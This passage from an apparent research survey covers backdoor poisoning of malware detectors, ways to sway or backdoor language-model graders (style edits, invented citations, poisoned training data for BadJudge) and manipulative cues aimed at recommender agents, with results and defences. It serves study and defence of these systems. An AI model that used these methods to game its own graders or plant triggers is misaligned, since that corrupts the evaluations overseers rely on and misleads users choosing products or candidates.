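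In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed how an attacker could use these platforms to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them, and the antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. A company then trains its detector on these programs, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker can then add the same trigger to malware to get it past the detector. This is clean-label poisoning, like the emails that taught a spam filter to treat "meeting" as a sign of spam, but those emails made the filter block legitimate messages.

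### How explanations of a model guide the choice of trigger

The trigger here is a combination of values for a few features, such as a count of certain items in the file. To choose it, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that researchers developed to explain the decisions of complex models. SHAP splits a model's output for one file into a contribution from each feature:

$$\text{log-odds of malware} = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

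The term $\phi_0$ is a starting value, and every other $\phi$ is one feature's contribution, which is positive if it pushes the decision towards "malware". In an invented example, a file starts at 0, gets +2.0 for the functions it uses and −0.5 for its date, and ends at 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 that it is malware. Anyone with the word counts could calculate such contributions directly for the naive Bayes spam filter. In a modern detector, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and SHAP approximates each feature's contribution.

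Adding up the size of a feature's contributions over many files shows how much influence it has. The attacker concentrates on influential features and must then choose a value for each. Severi and colleagues used only values that already occur in the data and compared three ways of choosing among them.

A model easily learns to associate a rare value with harmless software, because few genuine files contradict that association. It also easily learns the association for a common value to which it attaches little weight, and each such value looks more ordinary on its own. But if the attacker chooses the values separately, they usually form a combination found in no real program after three or four features. The third method avoids this by building the trigger one feature at a time. It picks a value that is common in harmless software and that the model already treats as a sign of harmless software,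 discards every file without that value, and repeats the search among the rest. Hundreds or thousands of real files may share the finished combination, even when it covers 32 features.

This last method blurs the distinction between exploiting a bias and planting one. The attacker starts with values that the clean model already associates with harmless software, as Skylight Cyber did with the game's strings, then uses poisoning to strengthen the association until it outweighs everything else in the file.

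### What the backdoor achieved

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. The Windows data came from EMBER, a public collection, and had 600,000 labelled training files, each described by 2,351 features. They trained two detectors on it, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). The PDF collection had 10,000 files and the Android collection about 129,000.

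They measured success by adding the trigger to malware that the clean detector had caught and counting how much of it the poisoned detector still caught. The baseline detection rate is therefore 100 per cent, and a lower rate means a more successful attack.

| Detector | What the attacker could do | Poisoned share of training files | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, boosted trees | Set any 8 features | 0.25% | 31% |
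| Windows, boosted trees | Set any 8 features | 1% | 3% |
| Windows, neural network | Set any 32 features | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, boosted trees | Set 17 features; query the model but not inspect it | 1% | 45% |
| PDF, random forest | Set 30 features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android, linear model | Add 30 features; no access to the model | 2% | 43% |

A company that checked the poisoned model on ordinary files would have noticed little change. For the boosted trees, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average, and the false alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

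The attack is limited to 17 features because real programs are hard to edit. Many of the 2,351 features summarise hashed text, which an attacker cannot easily control, and others are linked, so changing one changes another. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set the 17 features and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. It could apply the trigger for the boosted trees to 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still behaved harmlessly. Only 47 of the malicious programs could both take the trigger and still show malicious behaviour when run, compared with 93 that showed it before any change. An attacker who writes new malware to fit the trigger could avoid most of these losses.

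Three defences tried to remove the poisoned files before training. All three looked only at the 32 most influential features, on the assumption that the attacker would use those. An isolation forest, which flags files that are easy to separate from the rest, worked well when the trigger used rare values or values the model gave little weight. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 of the 300,000 harmless ones, and raised the boosted trees' detection of triggered malware from below 60 to 99 per cent. When the same algorithm looked at every feature, it found only about 1 per cent of the poisoned files.

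All three defences failed to isolate triggers copied from combinations in real harmless software. For the boosted trees, the isolation forest found 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files. A clustering method found 1,607 but also discarded more than 115,000 harmless files. A spectral-signature method, which looks for a direction in the data along which poisoned files stand out, found 328 and discarded 45,000 harmless files.

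These triggers were hard to find but weak. When they used only the 17 editable features, the boosted trees still caught 83 per cent of triggered malware, even without a defence. In the 2020 results, the attacker therefore had to choose between a strong trigger that a filter could remove and a hidden one that seldom worked.

### Later tests of the backdoor

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this choice resulted partly from which harmless files carried the trigger. A detector already classifies a typical harmless program correctly, so adding a trigger to it leaves almost no error for training to correct. If the program looks like malware to the detector, the "harmless" label produces a large error, which training can easily reduce by linking the trigger to that label.

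In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on the 2018 edition of EMBER and on part of its 2024 successor. They used boosted trees and poisoned 1 per cent of the training files, comparing randomly chosen harmless carriers with carriers that resembled malware. An attack succeeded if the poisoned detector passed a triggered malicious file that the clean detector had caught. Each pair of figures gives the 2018 result first.

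| How the attacker chose the trigger's values | Success, random carriers | Success, malware-like carriers | Malware-like carriers an isolation forest caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78%, 16% | 98%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Common values with little weight | 70%, 15% | 99%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 47%, 7% | 87%, 72% | 0%, 3% |
| New: low-weight values that occur together | 29%, 11% | 79%, 99% | 1%, 10% |
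| New: values high in the normal range | 46%, 10% | 94%, 93% | 6%, 29% |

The attack had become much weaker on the newer data with random carriers, but with malware-like carriers it was strong on both datasets, even with triggers that the isolation forest mostly missed. A clustering filter did better against the two new kinds of trigger, catching 27 to 44 per cent of the poisoned files. Results varied between the three runs of each test, with standard deviations of up to 19 percentage points. Utomo and colleagues edited only the lists of numbers that describe the programs, not the programs themselves, so they did not face the losses that Severi and colleagues measured.

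Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, altered real program files to attack two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes and that a company updates with newly collected files. They modified harmless programs until the detector rated them suspicious, rather than searching for ones that already resembled malware, and then added the trigger. With 1 per cent poison, adding the trigger alone got 5 per cent of malware past the older network. Modifying the harmless programs as well raised the average to between 65 and 73 per cent, depending on the method. For the newer network, the rate rose only from 10 to 14 per cent, although a more carefully designed trigger got almost all malware past it. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.3 percentage points.

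This approach could fail if the antivirus engines labelled the modified programs as malware. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of engines. An average of about 0.5 engines flagged each file, and only 1 per cent of the files reached the five detections that a common rule requires to count a file as malicious. Three published backdoor defences also had little effect. One of them identified none of the 320 poisoned files for the older network and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 99 to 56 per cent. The researchers checked that the modified programs were still valid files, but did not run them to see whether they worked.

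### When the labels are wrong

All these experiments assume that the antivirus engines label the submitted files correctly, but an attacker may be able to change the labels too. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) inserted small, inactive pieces of known malware into harmless Android apps and submitted 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Every one came back as malicious, flagged by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. When they repackaged more than 20,000 harmless apps without the inserted pieces, no engine flagged any of them.

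Lan and colleagues simulated adding such files to a training set of about 33,000 apps. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of harmless apps. With 1 per cent of the training apps mislabelled, the share of malware that one neural network caught fell from 55 to 43 per cent, but a model made of boosted trees lost only about one percentage point. In a targeted version, five altered copies of the TikTok app labelled as malware, or 0.015 per cent of the training data, were enough to make three detectors flag the real app when set to allow more false alarms. This attack harms a software company, whose users can no longer install its product without a warning, much as a poisoned spam filter harms the contractor whose bids it blocks.

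Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Malware that evades the engines enters the training data as harmless, so a successful deployment-time attack can become poisoning without any further effort. To measure how strong the effect might be, Košťál and Jureček labelled some of their evasive malware "harmless" and made it 0.5 per cent of a training set. The share of such malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26 to 93 per cent. Because they assigned the wrong labels themselves, the experiment does not show how often a platform's engines would all make the same mistake.

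### What each attack demands of the attacker and the vendor

Skylight Cyber needed a copy of the product and the skill to reverse-engineer it. Its researchers described themselves as having no expertise in AI, and the game is the only thing they mention buying to build the bypass. A poisoner does not need access to the victim's product but must know which features it measures. Severi and colleagues showed that a substitute model can stand in for the real one, as a trigger designed on their neural network lowered the boosted trees' detection by about 82 per cent. Both attackers therefore benefit when a vendor reveals its features.

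How much poison an attacker would need is harder to judge, because none of these experiments used a training set of commercial size. One per cent of the EMBER training set is 6,000 files. If the share of poisoned files matters rather than their number, the same attack on a commercial training set of ten million files would take 100,000 altered programs, which might attract attention, as the ransomware variants did at McAfee.

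Timing also favours the attacker who exploits an existing bias. The Cylance bypass worked as soon as Skylight Cyber found it, and the researchers could check every file before using it. A poisoner has to wait for the platform to distribute the files and for the vendor to train and ship a new model, and can't be sure that the vendor used the files. Skylight Cyber says vendors claim infrequent updates as an advantage of AI-based antivirus, with models that can last for years. A poisoner could therefore wait years for a new model, during which an existing bypass would keep working unless the vendor intervened.

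Once the strings are published, any malware author can use a bypass like Skylight Cyber's. A backdoor is at first useful only to whoever planted it, because nobody else knows the trigger. But a backdoor may affect more products, because several companies can train on files from the same platform. The game's strings exploited a peculiarity of one vendor's model.

Cylance had to change what its model measured and how much weight a few features could carry. The game really was harmless, so there was no bad training file to delete, and retraining on the same files with the same features would probably have produced the same bias. A backdoored detector can keep its design, but, as with the poisoned spam filter, someone has to find the bad files before retraining can help. Those files are correctly labeled, so the labels don't help identify them. An analyst who catches triggered malware by other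 means could search the training data for harmless programs with the same combination of values. The search should return little besides the poisoned files if the trigger uses rare values, but it may also return thousands of genuine programs if the attacker copied a natural combination.

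## Language models that grade answers

Marking a language model's answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model do it. Attackers have more freedom against such a grader than against a malware detector, because they can change an answer's length, layout and tone without changing its meaning.

### How a grader works

A grader is usually a general-purpose model that receives a question, an answer and some instructions, and returns a score. In pointwise grading, it scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 9. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Some developers instead fine-tune a smaller model on graded answers, which may let outsiders influence its training.

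Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval rank chatbots by how often a grader prefers their answers to those of a reference model. Developers also use graders to select training examples and supply the reward signal in training, so an undeserved score can affect later models. Language models also review scientific papers. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

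Two papers dated 22 October 2026 give very different impressions of AI reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four current models to review 200 papers that leading journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 to 100 per cent of the papers, depending on the model. Both papers can be right, since a review can contain useful comments and still end in an arbitrary verdict, and an attacker only needs to change the verdict.

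### What sways a grader

The best-known biases are towards formatting, length, position and a model's own outputs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured them in five graders using pairs of answers with the same content, which an unbiased grader should call a tie. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the answer without it.

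| Grader | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting here means headings, bullet points and bold type. Readers might reasonably prefer these, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time, while every model grader except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Two annotators are very few, and they agreed on only about half the pairs. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

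Length bias differs in direction between model families. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Claude's score comes from a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, so it is weak evidence of a real bias towards brevity, but the gap between Claude and Llama is harder to attribute to chance. The scores also changed when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, with Claude's moving to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. An attacker who pads every answer may therefore gain marks from one grader and lose them with another, or with the same grader under a different prompt.

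Position bias was at most 0.04 when Soumik showed the graders two identical answers, but it can still appear when the answers differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, although the newer GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant preference. An attacker who submits an answer rarely controls the order, so this bias is less useful to them than the others.

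Graders also tend to prefer their own writing, but much of this preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. The harmful preference, in which a grader favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the grader handled badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared each grader's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on another model's wrong answers. Only 51 per cent of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant, although these accounted for about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference.

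Somewhat newer graders gave contrary results in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which altered copies of 50 good answers by adding features such as extra length or an appeal to authority. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a detailed rubric, generally scored the altered copies lower than the originals. GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 out of 10 to 8.78 for longer answers and to 3.94 for answers with a wrong or irrelevant reference.

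The design makes this less reassuring, because the researchers chose the 50 answers for having scored 9 or 10 from GPT-4o, so no cue could raise them much. They also kept an altered copy only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94 from the same model. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, October 2026) still found automated paper reviewers vulnerable to manipulation.

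### Searching for a grader's biases by trial and error

Yang and colleagues built a program to find a grader's biases from changes in score. The program gets up to 25 attempts at each answer. It keeps the three best-scoring versions found so far and has a small language model edit one of them. The program can choose among eight kinds of edit, such as making the tone more cheerful or adding redundant sentences, headings or emoji.

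The program chooses edits by solving a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who must decide whether to stay with the one that has paid best or try another. "Contextual" means that the prediction depends on the question and the current answer, which we can call $x$. For each edit $b$, the program adds the gain it expects to a bonus for uncertainty:

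$$\text{value}(b) = \hat{g}_b(x) + \alpha\, u_b(x)$$

In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, adding headings has often worked, so its expected gain is 0.4 and its uncertainty is 0.1. The program has hardly tried emoji, which have an expected gain of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The totals are 0.5 for headings and 0.7 for emoji, so the program tries emoji next. If the score does not rise, the expected gain and uncertainty for emoji both fall, and the program goes back to headings.

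Yang and colleagues tested five graders, all since superseded by newer models: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B. They counted an attack as successful if the edited answer scored higher than the original. They report a success rate above 65 per cent and an average rise of 1.35 to 2.01 points on a 9-point scale, depending on the grader. The 65 per cent comes from the hardest case, pairwise grading, in which the attacker must reverse the verdict. On factual questions with pointwise grading, the rate was 96 per cent.

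Some edits change more than style. One adds an invented citation, and another claims that other evaluators liked the answer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each kind of edit preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Added length scored 1.00 and the invented citation scored 0.72. A false citation should lower the mark, so a grader that raises it is still making an error, but headings and emoji are clearer examples of a cue because they change only style.

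Edits that worked on one grader mostly failed on another. Yang and colleagues also ran a regression of score changes on features of the text. Longer answers and italics went with higher scores from all five graders, while special characters helped with some and hurt with others. (This is compatible with Soumik's results on length, because the two graders there that did not favour longer answers were not in this test.)

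For research papers, the gains depended heavily on the grader. The average review score rose from 5.67 to 7.63 with DeepSeek-R1 and from 5.28 to 7.44 with Gemini, but by less than half a point with each of the other three graders. AI models wrote the papers, and according to an appendix, the edited text was a review of each paper, not the paper itself, so it is unclear how much an author could raise a paper's score this way. Most of the defences Yang and colleagues tested did not stop the attack.

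### How much of the rise could be luck

Counting any higher score as a success can produce a high success rate even if the edits do nothing. The program compares one score for the original answer with the best of up to 25 later scores. Suppose a grader would give the unchanged answer a higher score on just one resubmission in twenty. The chance of at least one higher score in 25 tries would be

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72,$$

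which is already above 65 per cent.

Many graders vary at least this much. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The answers were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely, and for half the pairs the figure was 6 per cent or less. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent grader, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of cases from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

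Newer models still score inconsistently. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on a University of Auckland study, says that GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model in the study, repeated its score across ten reviews for only 56.5 per cent of papers. Scores vary less on narrow tasks. In *ListQA* (2026), a grader of fact lists gave the same score in all five runs for 86 to 90 per cent of answers.

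Resubmitting the unchanged answer 25 times would measure the effect of luck directly, but Yang and colleagues report no such control. Two of their baselines allow an indirect check because they also ran for 25 rounds and kept the best result. The table gives success rates on factual questions from two leaderboards.

| Test | One rewrite for clarity | Repeated rewrites for clarity | Random choice of edits | Learned choice of edits |
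|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 64% | 78% | 95% | 96% |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | 33% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 70% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | 54% | 70% | 69% | 77% |

The learned choice beat random edits by only 1 to 8 percentage points, so the bandit method contributes little. Random edits beat repeated rewriting by 5 to 17 points in three of the tests and did no better in the fourth, which suggests that exploiting the listed biases helps. But an attacker who ignores them and keeps asking for a clearer version still succeeds at least half the time. Some of those rewrites may be clearer and deserve the extra marks.

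Luck explains the size of the rise less well. On factual AlpacaEval questions with pointwise grading, the learned attack added 2.85 points on average, more than a grader whose scores vary by a point could produce. Repeated rewriting added 1.86 points in the same test, leaving about one point attributable to the biases. The regression is also evidence of bias, because it links changes in score to particular features of the text and apparently includes the failed attempts.

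The edits may have failed to transfer to other graders because each grader has its own biases, or because the original scores were lucky and would vanish if any grader, including the original one, marked the answers again. Yang and colleagues count the original grader's success as 100 per cent and do not have it mark the winning answers a second time.

Whether it matters to an attacker that a higher score came from luck or from the grader's bias depends on the rules. If a contest keeps the best of many scores, a lucky score counts as much as one gained through bias. If the attacker practises on a copy of the grader and then submits once, only the gains due to bias or real improvement carry over.

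### Making a grader harder to sway

Grading an answer repeatedly averages out chance variation but does not correct a stable bias. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the verdict from 50 trials 95 per cent of the time on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that each grader's severity hardly changed when the researchers turned off most of the randomness in its output, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

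Better instructions help some graders. Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, ran every comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Agreement with human judges on MT-Bench rose from 58 to 69.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5 to 71 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve significantly.

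This higher agreement did not come from removing the biases. Under the combined method, Claude's preference for formatting rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and GPT-4o's preference for length rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Soumik also used LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing and so closer to what an attacker would submit. Simply swapping the order of the answers and declaring a tie when the verdicts differed cut GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73 to 62 per cent, because a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74 to 87 per cent. An operator who chose a method by its results on ordinary answers could therefore pick one that does worse against bad answers designed to look good.

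Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, instead changed the order in which the grader works. Their grader first writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scores from those notes alone, and only then names a winner. They tested it with two equivalent summaries of a document, one of them padded. Padding shifted 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the longer summary under a simple prompt, but at most 2 per cent under the evidence-first method. Under a prompt that only listed the criteria, the shift rose to 9 to 14 per cent.

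The evidence-first graders declared more ties than graders with the simple prompt, but ties alone can't explain the result. The evidence-first graders declared ties for 82 to 94 per cent of equivalent pairs, and those with the simple prompt almost never did. However, the prompt that listed criteria also produced ties in 71 to 84 per cent of cases, and it was the easiest to exploit. All five graders were small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

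The most effective remedy in Yang and colleagues' own tests was to have another model rewrite every answer in a plain style before grading. On AlpacaEval, the average score of attacked answers fell from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the 6.29 that unattacked answers received after the same treatment. Some of the fall may have come from rescoring alone, since the attacked answers' original scores may have been high partly by chance. Rewriting costs money and can distort good answers. On Arena-Hard, it lowered the scores of unattacked answers from 6.09 to 5.45. It is also poorly suited to research papers, where the exact wording matters.

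### Planting a bias in a grader

An attacker who poisons a grader's training data can create a bias instead of searching for one. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 100,000 graded answers so that it would score new answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10 per cent of these examples with a trigger (a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure). They also fine-tuned a second model, which the attacker enters for grading, to include the trigger in everything it wrote. The grader then scored this model's answers to 80 MT-Bench questions.

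The experiment covered three levels of access to the grader's training:

- In web poisoning, the attacker publishes text that a developer may later collect, but does not choose the marks or which examples the developer uses. Tong and colleagues imitated this by adding the trigger only to answers that already had the top mark, which makes it clean-label poisoning.
- A malicious annotator writes examples and marks them, but does not decide which ones enter the training set. Here the researchers added the trigger to random answers and gave them all a 5.
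- With poisoned weights, the attacker controls the whole training process and offers the finished grader for download. The researchers added the trigger only to answers with lower marks and changed those marks to 5, so that nothing except the trigger could explain the top mark.

Each cell below gives the average score from the clean grader, followed by the score from the poisoned one.

| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
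|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Malicious annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Poisoned weights | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

GPT-4o-mini, which Tong and colleagues used as an outside check, gave the attacker's answers an average of only 1.6 to 1.7. An attacker who controls the weights could therefore get nearly full marks for poor answers. The same attack with a rare word also raised scores to 4.81 with Qwen1.5 7B as the grader and 4.69 with Llama 3 8B. All three graders date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models have superseded them.

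Web poisoning had a much weaker effect. The 20 per cent inflation of scores reported in the paper's summary, one point on the five-point scale, occurred only with the rare word. The other two triggers lowered the score slightly. The likely reason, as with malware triggers in typical harmless programs, is that the grader can already learn the right mark without the trigger.

According to the summary, poisoning 1 per cent of the data, or about 1,000 examples, triples the attacker's score. The average rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81 per cent of answers got the top mark. But this result assumes the attacker has full control of the training, and Tong and colleagues did not test such a low rate with weaker access.

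It is unclear whether the developer would notice the poisoning. Tong and colleagues checked normal behaviour by comparing the grader's scores for clean answers with GPT-4o-mini's. The clean grader's scores matched exactly only 42.5 per cent of the time, and the poisoned graders' between 24 and 55 per cent. Some poisoned graders were clearly worse at ordinary marking, but the clean grader's low agreement gives a developer a poor baseline for detecting the difference.

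### Merging as a remedy

Tong and colleagues' preferred remedy is model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. They merged the pointwise grader with one trained for pairwise grading. For the rare-word trigger with full access, the average score dropped from 4.90 to 1.62 and no answer received the top mark. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45 to 54 per cent. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the average score only to 2.79.

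Merging models takes little compute, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or find the poisoned examples. It also reversed the annotator's attack, lowering the score from 2.96 to 1.60. It didn't help against web poisoning, where the score went from 2.33 to 2.38. Tong and colleagues tested it only on the rare-word trigger. They attribute the effect to dilution of the backdoor, but they also say both merged models were poisoned, so it is not obvious why averaging them should dilute anything.

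### The two attacks on the same task

Neither paper runs both attacks on the same grader. The closest comparison is each rise in score as a share of the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores, which is 8 points for Yang and colleagues and 4 for Tong and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Change in score, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Style edits | Up to 25 scored attempts per answer | +13% to +25% |
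| Web poisoning | Examples in the training data | −8% to +25% |
| Malicious annotator | Examples and their marks | +8% to +56% |
| Poisoned weights | The whole training process | +56% to +85% |

On these figures, an attacker who poisons web text does no better than one who doesn't tamper with training, and often does worse. Poisoning is more effective when the attacker can also set the scores in the training data. Most leaderboards use general-purpose commercial models as graders, and outsiders can influence those models' training mainly through public text, so the style attack looks like the more practical threat to leaderboards. A company that downloads a grader, or fine-tunes its own on outside annotations, has more reason to worry about a backdoor.

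The comparison is rough because the starting points differ. Yang and colleagues began with good answers, which averaged 6.35 out of 9 on AlpacaEval and had little room to rise. Tong and colleagues began near the bottom of the scale. They showed that a backdoor can raise the score of a bad answer, but neither group tried this with style edits. The style figures also include any gains from luck, because that attack searched for the best score and the backdoor attack did not.

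The two attacks also require work at different times. An attacker who exploits the grader's style bias has to query the grader for every answer, and the results mostly don't carry over to other graders. An attacker who poisons the grader's training does all the work in advance and can then use the trigger on any answer without further tests, but only where the poisoned grader is in use.

An operator can replace a backdoored grader with a clean version, as with malware detectors, but ordinary training would probably reproduce a bias towards headings. Neither paper tests whether merging would reduce such a bias.

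Like evasive malware, a successful style attack could become poisoning if a developer uses the grader to choose training data. Gao and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 50 high-scoring answers that contained biased features. One grader gave the resulting model 8.46, compared with 8.86 for a model trained on 50 clean answers. Another gave them 8.57 and 8.51 respectively, slightly favouring the biased data, so the harm is uncertain at this small scale.

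## Language models that choose products, papers and job applicants

A grader marks one answer or compares two, while an assistant that shops, shortlists papers or screens job applicants picks from a larger set. It usually relies on descriptions written by people who want to be picked, such as sellers' product listings, authors' abstracts and applicants' résumés. An attacker therefore needs no special access, because they already write the description. The stylistic edits that sway graders may work here too, but most research on these assistants has tested claims about reputation, popularity and urgency.

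### A test built on near ties

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, built a benchmark called BiasRecBench with 200 choices in each of three areas: paper review, shopping and recruitment. Each choice has one best option, which is only slightly better than its rivals. If $S(o)$ is the quality score of an option, $o^*$ the best option and $o_i$ any other, then

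$$0 < S(o^*) - S(o_i) \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. In recruitment, the best candidate meets all three requirements (education, experience and skills) and every rival meets exactly two. In shopping, the best product has every attribute the shopper asked for and its rivals lack one. In paper review, the best option is an accepted paper that human reviewers scored above 7, and the rivals are borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6. The researchers chose narrow gaps because a capable model will find a much better option whatever the others claim, while a perfect tie has no right answer.

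They then added a cue to one of the weaker options. Some cues were claims about reputation, such as a famous affiliation or an endorsement. Others were claims of popularity, pressure to decide quickly, exaggerated language, irrelevant facts, extra length, a favourable place in the list, or a direct command to the model. Three of the measures matter most:

- Original accuracy is the share of choices in which the model picks the best option when no option has a cue.
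- Biased accuracy is the same share after one weaker option has received the cue.
- The bias success rate is the share of choices in which the model picks the option with the cue.

Suppose a model makes 100 choices. Without a cue, it picks the best option 90 times, weak option A 4 times and other weak options 6 times. Adding a cue to option A moves 20 choices to it from the best option and 2 from the other weak ones. Original accuracy is 90 per cent, biased accuracy is 70 per cent and the bias success rate is 26 per cent. But the model would have picked option A 4 times anyway, so the cue caused only 22 of those 26 choices. The correction can be large. In one recruitment test, GPT-4o picked the cued option 13 per cent of the time before the cue was added and 26.5 per cent of the time afterwards.

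Claims of authority did the most damage overall. Each cell below gives original accuracy followed by biased accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Papers | Shopping | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 → 57 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 83.5 → 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 → 60 | 86.5 → 76.5 | 64.5 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 → 68 | 89.5 → 84 | 80 → 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94 → 84 | 86 → 77.5 | 82 → 73.5 |

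Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the four models, lost the most accuracy in two of the three areas. In shopping, claims of popularity worked better than claims of authority and cut every model's accuracy by about 18 to 25 points. Pressure mostly failed to reduce accuracy: only GPT-4o lost much to sales pressure in shopping (18 points), and urgent notes on résumés made all four models slightly more accurate.

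Small differences in these results mean little. A model's accuracy without a cue should not depend on which cue comes later, yet Gemini 3 Pro's original accuracy in recruitment ranged from 56.5 to 91 per cent between tests. The drop of 42 points is larger than this 34.5-point range, but many of the other changes are much smaller than it.

### How known brands win, and how they lose

A familiar brand name can influence a model's product recommendations even when no one has added text to promote it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product came from a real brand and nine came from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

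This preference was weak when the products differed. In head-to-head comparisons, the models chose the unknown brand 64 to 80 per cent of the time when it had the smallest advantage tested, depending on whether that advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher is enough for the models to choose the unknown brand half the time. That figure is an average over three quite different models and does not hold for Claude Sonnet, which chose the better-rated unknown brand at most 42.5 per cent of the time.

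The researchers then made the specifications identical again and added marketing text to the unknown brand only. The table shows how often the unknown brand beat the known one with this text. Without the text, it won about 4 per cent of the time.

| Added wording | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
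| Social proof, such as testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% |
| A flattering reference point | 0% | 34% | 3% | 13% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% |
| Fear of missing out or losing | 0% | 25% | 2% | 10% |

Invented evidence worked much better than sales pressure. Chu and Hou estimate that the authority wording was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars or a 15 per cent discount. As the authority claims became more aggressive, GPT-4o-mini chose the unknown brand more often, but Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 55 to 9 per cent. A seller who doesn't know which model the customer uses could therefore lose sales by exaggerating.

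### When rivals copy the cue

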